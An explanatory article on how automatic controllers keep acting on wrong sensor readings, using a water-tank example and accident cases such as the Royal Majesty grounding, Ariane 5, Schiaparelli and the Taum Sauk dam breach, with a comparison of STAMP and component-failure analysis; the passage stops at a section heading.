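# How automated control acting on bad sensor readings causes physical harm, and where it can be stopped

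## Control loops, sensor readings and physical harm

In automatic control, a device or program keeps a physical process in a desired condition. It measures the process, calculates a response and operates a valve, pump or brake, often many times a minute and without a person approving each action. Refineries, waterworks and aircraft all depend on it. When a sensor reading is wrong, the controller usually acts on it anyway. This can cause tanks to overflow and reactors to overheat, sometimes while every piece of equipment is working as its designers intended.

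### The loop, step by step

Suppose a water tank has walls 5 m high. A pump fills it, users draw water from it, and an automatic level control is meant to hold the water at 4 m. When nobody is drawing water, the pump raises the level by 5 cm a minute.

The US standards agency NIST, in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control equipment, describes a control loop as an assembly of three kinds of device. A sensor measures some physical property and sends the value on. A controller, which may be a box of electronics or only a program, reads the sensors and issues commands. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or the tank's pump, carries out the commands and so changes the physical world. In the tank they work in a cycle:

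1. Measure. A sensor in the floor of the tank measures the pressure of the water above it.
2. Estimate. The controller divides that pressure by the density of water and by the strength of gravity, which gives a height.
3. Compare. It sets the height against the target of 4 m, which engineers call the set point.
4. Command. If the height is below the target, the controller runs the pump. Otherwise it stops the pump.
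5. Physical response. The water rises or falls, the pressure changes with it, and the cycle starts again.

According to NIST, a control loop's cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes. NIST calls a loop "closed" when its output affects its input. A pump that runs on a timer for an hour each morning, whatever the liquid level, is "open".

The height from step 2 is the controller's state estimate, its working description of the physical process, computed from readings and a model. In this example the estimate is a single number and the model is one line of school physics. On an aircraft, the estimate covers speed, attitude and whether the wheels are on the ground. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) calls this the "process model". The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, refers to the controller's "beliefs", which in software are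 only stored variables.

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how machines under software control withstand faults, writes the loop as three equations:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

For the tank, $x_k$ is the true water level at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command to the pump, and $w_k$ is the disturbance, here the water that users draw. The reading $y_k$ depends on the true level and on measurement error $v_k$. The last equation is the controller, a rule $\pi$ that turns the state estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and the target $r_k$ into a command. The true level does not appear in this equation, so the pump follows the estimate even when the estimate is wrong. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the reading and on the model used to compute it.

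### Safe states and interception points

NIST requires control systems to detect unsafe conditions and trigger actions that make them safe, so the designer must know which conditions are safe. A safe state is one in which people can leave the process without harm following. The tank has an obvious safe state, which is with the pump off.

Choosing "pump off" as the safe state for the example tank is easy only because nobody downstream depends on the water. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, a study of sensor accidents at French industrial sites, describes a plastics plant where a cooling tower's basin ran dry in July 2000. Dirt had fouled two level probes, one that should have opened the valve to top up the water and another that should have raised an alarm in the control room. The reactor lost its cooling, the reaction ran away, and the plant lost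 65 tonnes of polymer. If the example tank had fed that reactor, "pump off" would have been the dangerous state. Some processes have no single command that is safe at all times, which limits what any automatic protection can do.

An interception point is any place between a wrong reading and physical damage where something or someone can stop or weaken the action. For example, a smaller pump controlled by the same wrong reading still overfills the tank, but more slowly, so someone may have time to notice and stop it.

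### Ways a reading can be wrong

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on faulty sensors in smart homes, distinguishes "fail-stop" faults, in which the sensor goes dead, from faults in which it keeps producing data but the data is incorrect. By convention, a stuck-at fault replaces the true reading with a constant $s$ for a time, and drift adds an error $d(k-\tau)$ that grows steadily from its start at time $\tau$. Other faults of this second kind are noise, which is unusual scatter, and short-lived spikes and outliers. Usage varies, however. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) calls a constant offset "drift" and uses magnitudes from aerospace work, ranging from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value. In the tank, a 1.2% offset means 5 cm of excess water, which would not matter, but a 25% offset brings the water to the rim.

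Three other faults matter for control. A reading can be correct but late, it can be forged, or it can be an accurate measurement of the wrong quantity. The table shows what each fault does to the tank and whether the controller can detect it using only its one sensor, its record of past readings and its program.

| Fault | What happens at the tank | Can the controller detect it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
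| Missing | No reading arrives. If the program stores a blank as zero, the tank looks empty and the pump starts. | Yes, provided somebody wrote the check |
| Stuck | The reading stays at 3 m while the water rises. | Sometimes. A flat reading with the pump running is suspicious, but users drawing at the same rate produce one too |
| Drifting | The reading sinks 1 cm a day below the truth. The controller keeps the *reading* at 4 m, and in 100 days the water is at the rim. | No |
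| Noisy | The reading jumps about the target and the pump starts and stops until it wears out. | Usually, from the scatter, though ripples on the water look alike |
| Delayed | The reading is 20 minutes old, so the pump runs 20 minutes past the target, which takes the water to the rim. | Only if readings carry the time at which the sensor took them |
| Falsified | An intruder replays yesterday's ordinary readings. | Not if the forgery is plausible |
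| Accurate, wrong quantity | The pressure is right, but the liquid is lighter than water. | No |

The French Ministry of Ecology's study describes false information from a working sensor as the most difficult kind to detect. In one of its cases, from January 2009, a refinery was filling a petrol tank whose level gauge had an offset of 4 m, a fault staff had known about for eight days. In the afternoon a separate mechanical alarm, triggered when the tank's floating roof touches it, signalled a high level. The gauge showed 10.04 m at that moment, well below the high-level mark of 14.6 m. The procedure called for stopping the pumps, but filling continued. The system sent an error message only when the gauge came to rest at about 11.1 m, more than two hours later, because the level in a tank that is filling should not be constant. By the time a technician arrived, there was petrol in the basin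 around the tank. The software could detect the stuck reading but not the offset that caused the spill.

A controller may detect a fault without being able to identify it. The blog essay *Every Automated System Is a Control System* describes a warehouse loading dock where a loose connection made a door sensor flicker. The control logic could not distinguish the flicker from a door opening and closing very fast. It locked the bay, which was the safe choice, and a technician needed four hours to find the wire. The story is an anecdote about an unnamed warehouse, but the ambiguity is real and not specific to doors.

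Forged readings differ from other bad readings because an attacker can design them to pass whatever test the controller applies. Bulusu notes that attackers have injected disturbances shaped to match the noise an estimator expects, and that replayed messages on Modbus, a common industrial protocol, can pass for legitimate sensor updates. NIST adds that attackers may also send false information to human operators, either to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke them into a harmful action.

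### Controller failure, sensor failure and a false picture

After an overflow, people tend to use "the system failed" to describe at least three different situations, each of which needs a different repair.

In a controller failure, the controller gives a bad command despite a good sensor reading. For example, the sensor correctly reads 4.2 m, but the program has frozen and the pump keeps running. Leveson objects to the word "failure" for software, because software does not wear out; it causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. The objection is fair, and it places much of the blame on the specification rather than the machine. Outright breakdowns of the control logic also seem to be rarer than sensor or actuator faults. The French study cites a reliability database from ten international oil companies, covering 1981 to 2009, in which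 processing units account for 8% of malfunctions in automated control and safety equipment, against 42% for sensors and 50% for actuators. These figures are old, come from one industry, and do not count a badly specified program as a malfunction. An actuator that jams with the pump running can also cause a flood, which is why *Look Out for Sluggish Control Systems* (2019), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), tells plant staff to check sensors, logic and control devices.

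When a sensor fails, a control system can cause harm by responding correctly to a wrong reading. At a French food company in 1994, a float that should have risen and shut off the supply pump jammed in a 2,250-litre fuel tank. The tank overflowed into a retention basin whose drain somebody had left open, and 1,000 litres ran out and polluted a river. Thomas (2020), in *STPA intro*, a set of teaching slides, describes a Learjet 60 whose crew tried to abandon a take-off in South Carolina in 2008. A bursting tyre had damaged the landing gear sensors, so the computer estimated that the aircraft was flying. It ignored the pilots' command for reverse thrust, as it should in flight, and increased thrust instead. The aircraft was a total loss. Thomas says the control system operated exactly as designed, though he warns that the accident had many factors.

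A controller's estimate can be wrong even when the sensor and controller both work. Suppose the owner of the example tank switches from water to a fuel with 80% of water's density, and nobody changes the program. The pressure sensor is still accurate, but the controller still divides by the density of water, so its estimate is always 80% of the true level. It stops the pump at an estimated 4 m, when the fuel is at 5 m and level with the rim. A technician who tests the sensor will find no fault, and a second pressure sensor would give the same reading.

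Bulusu calls this a control-semantic fault, meaning that the physical and computed interpretations of the system no longer match, and gives the example of a drone that takes on a heavier load while its control settings stay the same. The French study includes an industrial case from February 2007, at a chemical plant that confirmed the position of a large valve by counting the turns of the motor that drove it. The coupling between the motor and the valve broke, but the sensor and controller did not. The motor turned the right number of times and the sensor counted correctly, but the valve stayed open, and six tonnes of cracked gas escaped into the air on restart.

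It is unclear how often failures occur because a sensor measures the wrong thing. Bulusu holds that such mismatches often account for a large portion of real failures. The closest category in the French study, sensors unsuited to their function, accounted for up to 31% of accidents with a defective sensor, depending on the industry. That category also includes badly set alarm thresholds and wrong measuring ranges, so the share for sensors that measure the wrong thing must be smaller.

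Leveson still looks for failed parts but argues that this is no longer enough, because losses also come from interactions among components that all work as designed. Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level, an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare (the burner for waste gas), as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. The closure also trapped gas from a runaway reaction, and the reactor burst. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to show the hot spots where the reaction had started. The readings were therefore incomplete, but replacing a faulty component would not have prevented the explosion.

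### The phrase "automation momentum"

"Automation momentum" is an informal term for the tendency of an automated system to keep acting after its inputs have become unreliable. There is no established literature under that name in control engineering or in functional safety (the discipline of making protective equipment dependable).

The idea is old, and the terms to search for are "literal minded" and "wrong, strong, and silent". Woods (2015), in lecture slides on human work with machines, calls machines "literal minded" because they cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in, and traces the contrast with human beings to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. The title of a 2024 journal article, *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, describes automation that is wrong about its situation, has the authority to act on the error and gives no sign of it.

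Unlike a moving ship, which needs distance to stop, a control program has no momentum and could stop the pump at its next cycle. It keeps the pump running because nothing in its inputs or rules triggers a stop. The physical process does have momentum, because water still in the pipe or heat already in the reactor continues to have an effect after the controller has given the right command.

### From wrong reading to damage

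Bulusu's terms help trace a wrong reading through the loop. A *fault* is a deviation in a signal, an *error* is the resulting deviation in the state estimate, and a *failure* occurs when the error breaks a limit that matters for safety or for the system's task. Suppose the tank's sensor sticks at 3 m while the water is actually at 3 m and nobody is drawing any.

1. **The reading stops following the water (minute 0).** This is the fault. The earliest interception point is a check on the reading, for instance against a second sensor of another type or against the volume that the pump has delivered.
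2. **The estimate stays at 3 m, and the controller keeps the pump on.** The error has become an action. A limit on the controller can interrupt it here: a rule that the pump never runs longer than 30 minutes at a stretch, after which the system falls back to "pump off", stops the water at 4.5 m.
3. **The water passes 4 m at minute 20 and goes on rising.** At 4.6 m a float switch with its own wiring can cut the pump's power without involving the controller. A wide overflow pipe at 4.8 m needs no electricity at all. These are an independent shutdown and a physical barrier.
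4. **Somebody may notice.** A person can stop the pump at any minute, so this interception point has no fixed place in the chain. Much depends on where the person is. Beside the tank the rising water is obvious, while the screen in the control room shows 3 m.
5. **The water goes over the rim (minute 40).** This is the failure, and the 40 minutes before it are the process safety time, within which every one of these measures has to work. If the tank holds water, the floor gets wet. If it holds petrol, the damage depends on what the vapour reaches.

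## Why a controller keeps acting on wrong readings

In the tank example, the pump ran for 40 minutes because a stuck sensor kept giving the same level reading. A control program can also keep acting on bad information because of how it receives readings, fills gaps in them, computes its commands or stores its state estimate. The physical process can keep moving even after the program has stopped. Several of the accidents below involved more than one of these mechanisms.

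### Readings without a mark of validity

A controller receives a sensor reading as a number. Separate information indicates whether that number is a fresh measurement, a guess or an error message. This information affects the control program only if the sensor's maker designed the sensor to send it and the controller's programmer wrote code to read it.

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB (1997), the US accident investigator, the antenna cable of the satellite navigation (GPS) receiver had come apart far enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning. It now calculated the ship's position from the last known one and the ship's assumed motion, with no way to detect drift caused by wind or current. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the marine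 electronics trade association, explains why the autopilot accepted these positions:

1. The receiver set the validity bits in its messages to "invalid", as its designers had intended.
2. It still labelled the messages as GPS data, because the industry's data standard had no label for dead reckoning.
3. The autopilot, which came from another manufacturer, selected its source by that label and did not check the validity bits. Its designers expected a failed GPS to send either empty fields or a position that had stopped changing.
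4. A dead-reckoned position is neither empty nor frozen, so the autopilot steered by it and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea.

Another NTSB letter (1997) notes that the central display switched to dead-reckoned positions with no noticeable change. The receiver sounded an alarm for one second in the chart room behind the console and showed some very small letters on its own screen. The installer had not connected the loud external alarm. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* puts the error at about 15 miles after 34 hours of north-east wind, which is a little under half a mile an hour and too gradual to show up as a jump on a chart.

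On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, a guidance unit failed about 37 seconds into the flight sequence and sent out a diagnostic bit pattern. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

### Held values

When readings stop arriving, the program still needs a number, and a common choice is to reuse the last good one. For short gaps this works well. If the level $x$ in a tank can change by at most $r_{\max}$ per minute, a value held since time $t_0$ is wrong by no more than

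$$|x(t) - x(t_0)| \le r_{\max}\,(t - t_0)$$

In the example tank, the pump raises the level by 5 cm a minute, so keeping the last reading during a ten-second gap in the data causes an error of less than 1 cm. This is safer than storing the gap as a zero, which would start the pump.

The bound grows for as long as the program holds the value. A broken sensor cable can flood the tank or empty it, depending on when it breaks. Suppose it breaks when the water is at 3.9 m and the pump is running. The controller holds 3.9 m, which is below the 4 m target, so the pump keeps running and the water reaches the rim 22 minutes later. If the cable had broken at 4.1 m with the pump off, the pump would have stayed off and the tank would have run dry as people used the water.

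When a program holds the last good value, the level chart shows a flat line, just as it would with a stuck sensor. Dead reckoning is harder to spot because the program adds assumed motion to the last good position, so the position keeps changing. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had an alarm for positions that stopped changing, which would have caught a held value. Detecting an extrapolated position requires comparing it with another measurement.

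### Integral windup

Suppose the owner of the example tank replaces the on-off pump with an inlet valve that can stand anywhere between closed and fully open. The simplest rule opens the valve in proportion to the error, which is the target minus the reading, at 10% of full opening per metre. This rule has a weakness. If users draw water at a rate that needs the valve 30% open, the level has to stay 3 m below target to produce that 30%. Engineers therefore add an integral term, which sums the error over time and keeps moving the valve until the error is zero:

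$$\Delta u(t) = K\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau\right]$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the change in valve opening, $e$ is the error, and $K$ is the gain, set to 10% per metre. The integral time $T_i$, set to 10 minutes, is the time the integral term takes to equal the proportional term when the error is constant.

Now let the water stand at the 4 m target with the valve 30% open, exactly matching what users draw. The gauge slips and sticks at 3 m, which is 1 m below target. The error is then 1 m for as long as the gauge is stuck, and the formula becomes

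$$\Delta u(t) = 10\left(1 + \frac{t}{10}\right)\ \text{per cent}$$

with $t$ in minutes. The valve opens by a further 10% at once, by 20% after ten minutes and by 70% after an hour, when it is fully open. On a chart, an observer would see a flat level reading next to a valve command that climbs in a straight line.

The controller's calculation would be correct in a real shortage, where adding water would shrink the error and the valve would settle. When the gauge is stuck, adding water doesn't change the reading, so the error doesn't shrink. Gas pressure regulators kept opening for a similar reason before the 2018 Merrimack Valley explosions in Massachusetts. MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor.

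"Windup" is the continued growth of the integral term after the valve is fully open. When the gauge recovers, the valve does not start to close until this excess is gone. The usual remedy is to freeze the term when the valve reaches the end of its travel or to cap it at a fixed value. The table compares these options, assuming that each 1% of opening beyond what users draw raises the water by 1 mm a minute, and that the gauge comes free after two hours, with the water at the 5 m rim.

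| Integral term | Valve opening after one hour | Water reaches the rim after | Time from gauge recovery until inflow falls to what users draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 36 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Frozen once the valve is fully open | 100% | 36 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Capped at 20% | 60% | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Left out | 40% | 100 minutes | None |

Limits on the integral term greatly shorten the recovery, but they do little to prevent the overflow. The 20% cap delays it by four minutes. Even with no integral term the tank overflows, because the proportional term also responds to a shortage that does not exist. A tight cap can also keep the level below target in normal operation. If users' demand rises enough that the valve has to open another 30%, the capped integral term supplies only 20%, and the level has to stay 1 m below target for the proportional term to supply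 the other 10%.

### Errors carried forward: the Schiaparelli lander

An integral term stores past errors in the controller's output, and a state estimate can store them too. The clearest case is Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016.

The lander's gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, but not which way it was pointing. A Sun sensor supplied the starting attitude (the lander's orientation in space) before it entered the atmosphere. From then on the software added up the turns:

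$$\hat{\theta}_{k+1} = \hat{\theta}_k + \omega_k\,\Delta t$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimated attitude, $\omega$ the measured rate of turn and $\Delta t$ the time between readings. A single wrong $\omega$ puts an error into $\hat{\theta}$, and correct readings afterwards do nothing to remove it. They only add correct turns to a wrong starting point.

The times below come from *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report. The two greater heights come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

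| Time (UTC), 19 October 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys at a height of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. Within about two seconds the capsule turns faster than the gyroscope unit can measure. |
| 14:46:03 | A timer releases the front heat shield, at 7.8 km. |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on and measures distances correctly. |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts to use the radar for navigation, although the radar and the gyroscope-based estimate disagree. |
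| 14:46:49 | The software releases the back shell and parachute. |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start. |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at about 3.7 km. |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s (540 km/h). |

When the parachute filled, the capsule swung to and fro about 2.5 times a second, and the gyroscope unit reached the top of its range and set a "saturation" flag. While the flag was on, the software calculated as if the capsule were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum measurable rate. It kept adding up this rotation, although real swings to and fro largely cancel out. Its estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander nearly upside down in its calculations.

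The flag stayed on for about a second. The project team had expected it to last 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only that long. The swinging soon died down to less than 3 degrees and the gyroscope unit gave plausible readings again, but the attitude estimate stayed wrong.

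The error had no visible effect until the radar came on. Radar measures the distance $r$ along the direction in which it points, so the software calculated height as

$$h = r\cos\hat{\theta}$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so for a lander 3.7 km up and hanging almost vertically, the formula gives a height of about −3.6 km, which is below the surface of Mars. No part of the software checked whether that height was possible.

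A consistency check detected that the radar and the gyroscope-based estimate disagreed. When the disagreement had lasted more than five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. They had considered only radar faults as a cause of disagreement, so the software had no step for checking whether the attitude estimate was wrong.

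The negative height was below the limit for releasing the parachute, so the software released the parachute. The software was also set to switch off the thrusters when the sum of the lander's potential and kinetic energy fell below a threshold. The large negative height put the sum below that threshold immediately, and the thrusters stopped after three seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander then switched on the systems meant for use on the ground while it was still falling.

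An observer with all the data would have seen a healthy gyroscope unit, a healthy radar and a calculated height that dropped from kilometres above the ground to below it within a second. The radar echoes were a simpler clue that the lander was not upside down, because an upside-down lander would have pointed its radar at the sky and received none.

### Sequences that do not recheck their starting conditions

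Each step of Schiaparelli's descent began when a timer ran out or a calculated value crossed a limit. Many industrial operations work the same way. A program for filling a tank may check that the drain is closed, open the inlet and wait for the level to reach 4 m. If somebody opens the drain a minute later, a program that checks the drain only at the start will keep adding water while it drains out. The screen will show a normal filling step that is taking longer than usual.

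*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the inquiry into the rocket's loss, describes software that relied on an assumption that stopped being true at lift-off. Before launch, this software in the guidance units works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On earlier Ariane rockets, this alignment program ran for 50 seconds after the guidance unit entered flight mode. This let the crew resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more, which was useful once, in 1989.

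Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the sensor alignment program to run after lift-off, but the project kept this feature to avoid changing software that worked. The program never checked whether the rocket was still on the ground, so after lift-off it treated the rocket's real movement as sensor errors. The sensors were working, but on Ariane 5's flight path one of the resulting numbers caused an error when the software converted it to another format, and the processor shut down.

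The controls involved in the 2014 Moerdijk reactor explosion had a similar gap. Leveson points out that the protection system did not reset automatically after it closed the gas outlet. The control system also had no rule to stop the warm-up when pressure and temperature reached unsafe levels.

### Processes that keep moving

Even a correct command takes time to have an effect. If the example tank's inlet valve closes at a steady pace over two minutes, it lets in as much water during that time as a fully open valve does in one minute. A runaway reaction also supplies its own heat, so switching off the heating may come too late. At Moerdijk, staff warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. Further warming caused more of this reaction, until the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves.

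A controller can mistake a process that is still running for a command that never took effect. *STAMP-Based Analysis of SBS Tank 731 Overflow Accident* (Leveson, Stringfellow and Thomas) examines an acid spill at a refinery. A control room operator opened a valve to send acid to the tank, but the flow meter showed no flow. At 09:25, with the level at about 7.7 feet, the operator tried the valve again for about two minutes and then closed it. The level reached 8.5 feet at 09:37, and the tank seems to have overflowed at 09:50, releasing sulphur dioxide that burned workers' eyes and throats.

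Acid left in the pipe would have raised the level for a while and then tapered off. The level kept rising for more than 20 minutes, which suggests that acid was still flowing in. Leveson and colleagues list a valve stuck open as a possible cause. The operator could not confirm that the valve had closed. At first, both explanations would have looked the same in the control room, with the valve commanded shut and the level rising.

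### Leveson's account and the component-failure view

Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* presents a general theory that covers all of these cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a system is safe while its controllers, which include people and managers, keep it within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure. Each controller acts on a process model, its representation of the process it controls, and accidents can happen when the model no longer matches the process. The model may be wrong from the start, or the feedback that updates it may be incorrect, missing or delayed. STAMP also covers faulty control rules and broken parts.

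Under the older component-failure view, investigators look for the part that broke and the chain of events that followed. The remedies are better parts, backup parts and barriers between one event and the next.

Schiaparelli fits STAMP well. The inquiry found no sign that any component had failed, and the software did what its specification required. A search for a broken part would therefore find nothing, while a STAMP analysis would identify the wrong attitude estimate and the lack of any feedback that could correct it. But the crash also depended on how long one device kept its saturation flag set, which nobody had measured when the project accepted the device. Strictly checking the device against what the rest of the design assumed about it could have prevented the crash.

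On Ariane 5, designing for component failure made matters worse. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, where a spare can take over, so they specified that a guidance processor should shut down after any error. The rocket's two guidance units ran identical software, so the same error shut down both. Lions describes a bias towards guarding against random failure throughout the rocket's development.

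The Royal Majesty is a better case for the older view, because a cable came apart, which is a plain component failure. The NTSB (1997) concluded that a failure modes and effects analysis, the standard method of listing how each part can fail and what follows, could have revealed that the autopilot needed to check the validity bits. STAMP also explains why that check was missing, since two manufacturers had made different assumptions about the same data. But the traditional method would probably have found the problem if somebody had applied it to the whole bridge system.

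Faulty instruments and the operator's process model both help explain the refinery spill. The flow meter was broken, and one of the tank's two level transmitters had been erratic since January 2006, although nobody wrote a repair order until July 2008. Repairs would have removed much of the danger, but the faults alone do not explain why the operator disabled a high-level alarm from the transmitter that worked. Leveson and colleagues trace this to the operator's process model, in which the alarm looked false because the flow meter read zero. They admit that their reconstruction is partly guesswork. They label their own diagram of the refinery's controls "almost surely incorrect", and they left the two level indicators out of the operator's process model because they were not sure what the indicators had shown.

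STAMP has two weaknesses that these cases do not show. First, it does not measure risk by probability, so a designer cannot use it to judge whether a second sensor or a better valve would prevent more accidents. Reliability records such as the oil companies' database can help with that comparison. Second, a mismatch is easy to find in hindsight, because after an accident someone's understanding of the process nearly always turns out to have been wrong.

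Predicting accidents is a harder test of STAMP, and there is little evidence on it. Leveson reports a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, in which two expert teams analysed the same section of a fertiliser plant without knowing that an incident had occurred there. One team used HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, which works through deviations such as "no flow". It produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas valve that had contributed to a hydrogen fire. The other team used STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, and found the causes of the incident with fewer than half as many people and in less than half the time. The result is promising, but it comes from a single plant, and Leveson developed STAMP. She also writes that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. HAZOP considers more than component failures, so the study does not directly compare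 STAMP with a method that considers only those.

### Why designers often choose continuation

These accidents might suggest that a controller should stop whenever a reading looks doubtful. But stopping has a cost too. Let $S$ be the cost of a stop, $H$ the cost of the accident and $p$ the probability that carrying on leads to it. If a stop always prevents the accident, it is worth making when

$$S < pH, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{S}{H}$$

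If stopping a pump costs $500 and an overflow costs $50,000, the controller should stop the pump as soon as the probability of an overflow exceeds 1%. The controller is right to stop each time, but up to 99 out of 100 stops will turn out to be needless. Staff see the money lost to needless stops but rarely see the accidents that stops prevent, so they have a reason to ask for a higher threshold or bypass the stop.

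Stopping can be expensive even when the fault is small. At the warehouse where a loose wire locked a loading bay, the call-out cost $800 and the lost work cost more, according to *Every Automated System Is a Control System*. The owner had declined remote diagnostics to save $200 per bay, though they would have shortened the stop.

In flight, $S$ can be as large as $H$, in which case no value of $p$ justifies a stop. Lions concludes that the decision to halt Ariane 5's guidance processor "finally proved fatal", because the unit could not work out its attitude again after a shutdown. Schiaparelli's designers faced a similar choice with the radar. Using its readings was reasonable, because the lander would certainly crash without them and might land with them. The designers' mistake was to combine those readings with an attitude estimate they had never thought to question.

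A stopped plant also has to start again, which can be more dangerous than normal running. The explosion at Moerdijk happened during a restart after a short maintenance stop. The automatic control system was set up for normal operation and was of little or no use to the operators during startup. A designer who adds an automatic stop to such a plant has to include the risk of each extra restart in $S$.

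Both space inquiries recommended a middle course between stopping and carrying on unchanged. The Lions report suggests that Ariane 5's guidance computers could have kept sending their best estimates of attitude after the error. The Tolker-Nielsen report argues that Schiaparelli could have used its radar to work out which way was down, and might then have landed in a simpler control mode.

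## Three industrial accidents traced from sensor to damage

In October 2005, staff at a reservoir in Missouri knew that their level readings had become too low. They kept pumping but set the pumps to stop at a reading two feet lower than before. Less than ten weeks later, the reservoir overflowed and its wall collapsed. Three days earlier, a petrol tank had overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England while its gauge showed a constant level. In the third accident, a wave of gas fires and explosions in Massachusetts in 2018, the pressure regulators worked as designed.

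### Taum Sauk, 14 December 2005

Taum Sauk is a pumped storage plant. At night its two reversible turbines pump water up to a reservoir on a flattened mountain top, and by day the water flows back down and drives them. No river feeds the upper reservoir, so in practice only the pumps could overfill it. The reservoir held 5.4 million cubic metres of water inside a ring-shaped bank of rock two kilometres long, topped by a concrete wall 10 ft (3 m) high.

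The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such dams, sent investigators and appointed an independent panel. The panel's report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), describes a control loop much like that of the example tank. Three pressure sensors hung in a plastic pipe on the inner slope, at an elevation of about 1500 ft. The controller converted each pressure into a water level and averaged the three. It stopped one pump when the average reached 1592 ft and the other at 1596 ft.

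The lowest panel of the wall stood at 1596.99 ft, leaving a one-foot margin that a single pump could fill in about 15 minutes. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), the sensors could be wrong by 0.58 ft, more than half the margin, even when everything was working properly.

The margin had once been wider. The plant's old painted gauge had sunk about a foot as the bank settled, so when it showed 1596 ft the water was at 1595 ft. In late 2004 the operating company, AmerenUE, replaced the instruments with ones that measured true elevation but kept 1596 ft as the operating level, so the water then rose about a foot closer to the top.

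#### How the reading went wrong

AmerenUE changed the instruments because it was fitting a waterproof liner to the reservoir. To avoid drilling through the liner, it hung the sensor pipes on two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. Water from the pumps moved the pipes around, fasteners broke, and the pipes bowed sideways. The sensors' own cables ended in a box on top of the wall, so when a pipe bowed, it pulled the sensors upwards.

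A sensor that has risen has less water above it. If the controller assumes that the sensor is at elevation $z_0$, but it has risen by $\Delta z$, then for a pressure $p$, water density $\rho$ and gravity $g$:

$$\hat{h} = z_0 + \frac{p}{\rho g}, \qquad h = z_0 + \Delta z + \frac{p}{\rho g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{h} = h - \Delta z$$

The estimated level $\hat{h}$ is lower than the true level $h$ by the distance the sensor has risen. Averaging several sensors did not correct this error because they all hung in the same pipe.

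The dangerous error came from the sensors' position. Tests after the accident showed that the two sensors then in use responded evenly to pressure. One had a temperature fault, but Hendron and colleagues point out that in cold water this would have made the reading too high and stopped the pumps early.

#### Timeline

The dates and times come from Hendron and colleagues and FERC.

| Date and time | Event |
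|---|---|
| 25 September 2005 | Winds from the remains of Hurricane Rita drive water over the wall and cut gullies at its foot. The backup probes give no signal. |
| 27 September | Staff find the water four inches from the top of the wall while the display shows 1596 ft. They remove one sensor from the average because it disagrees with the other two, and add 0.4 ft to the result. |
| 3–4 October | Staff find the bent pipes and recognise that the readings are too low. |
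| 7 October | They lower the cut-off for the last pump from 1596 to 1594 ft. |
| 23 November | They have the materials for a repair, but the diver may not be free before the end of the year. |
| 13 December, 05:50 | A pressure gauge in the power plant indicates a level 4.2 ft above the reservoir reading. |
| 13 December, 23:20 | With both pumps running, the level reading drops by 1.5 ft within a minute. |
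| 14 December, about 04:40 | The controller stops one pump at a reading of about 1592 ft. |
| 04:55 to 05:07 | Water begins to run over the lowest panel. FERC's estimate is the earlier time, the panel's the later. |
| 05:15 | An operator stops the other pump by hand at a reading of 1593.7 ft. The bank gives way at about the same moment. |
| 05:41 | The county's emergency line receives a call about water on the highway. |

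The flow through the gap peaked within 10 minutes at about 7,700 cubic metres a second, and the reservoir was empty within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's house, caught motorists on a highway and wrecked the park's campground. Nobody died. A second dam, at the foot of the mountain, held most of the water.

#### Why each interception point failed

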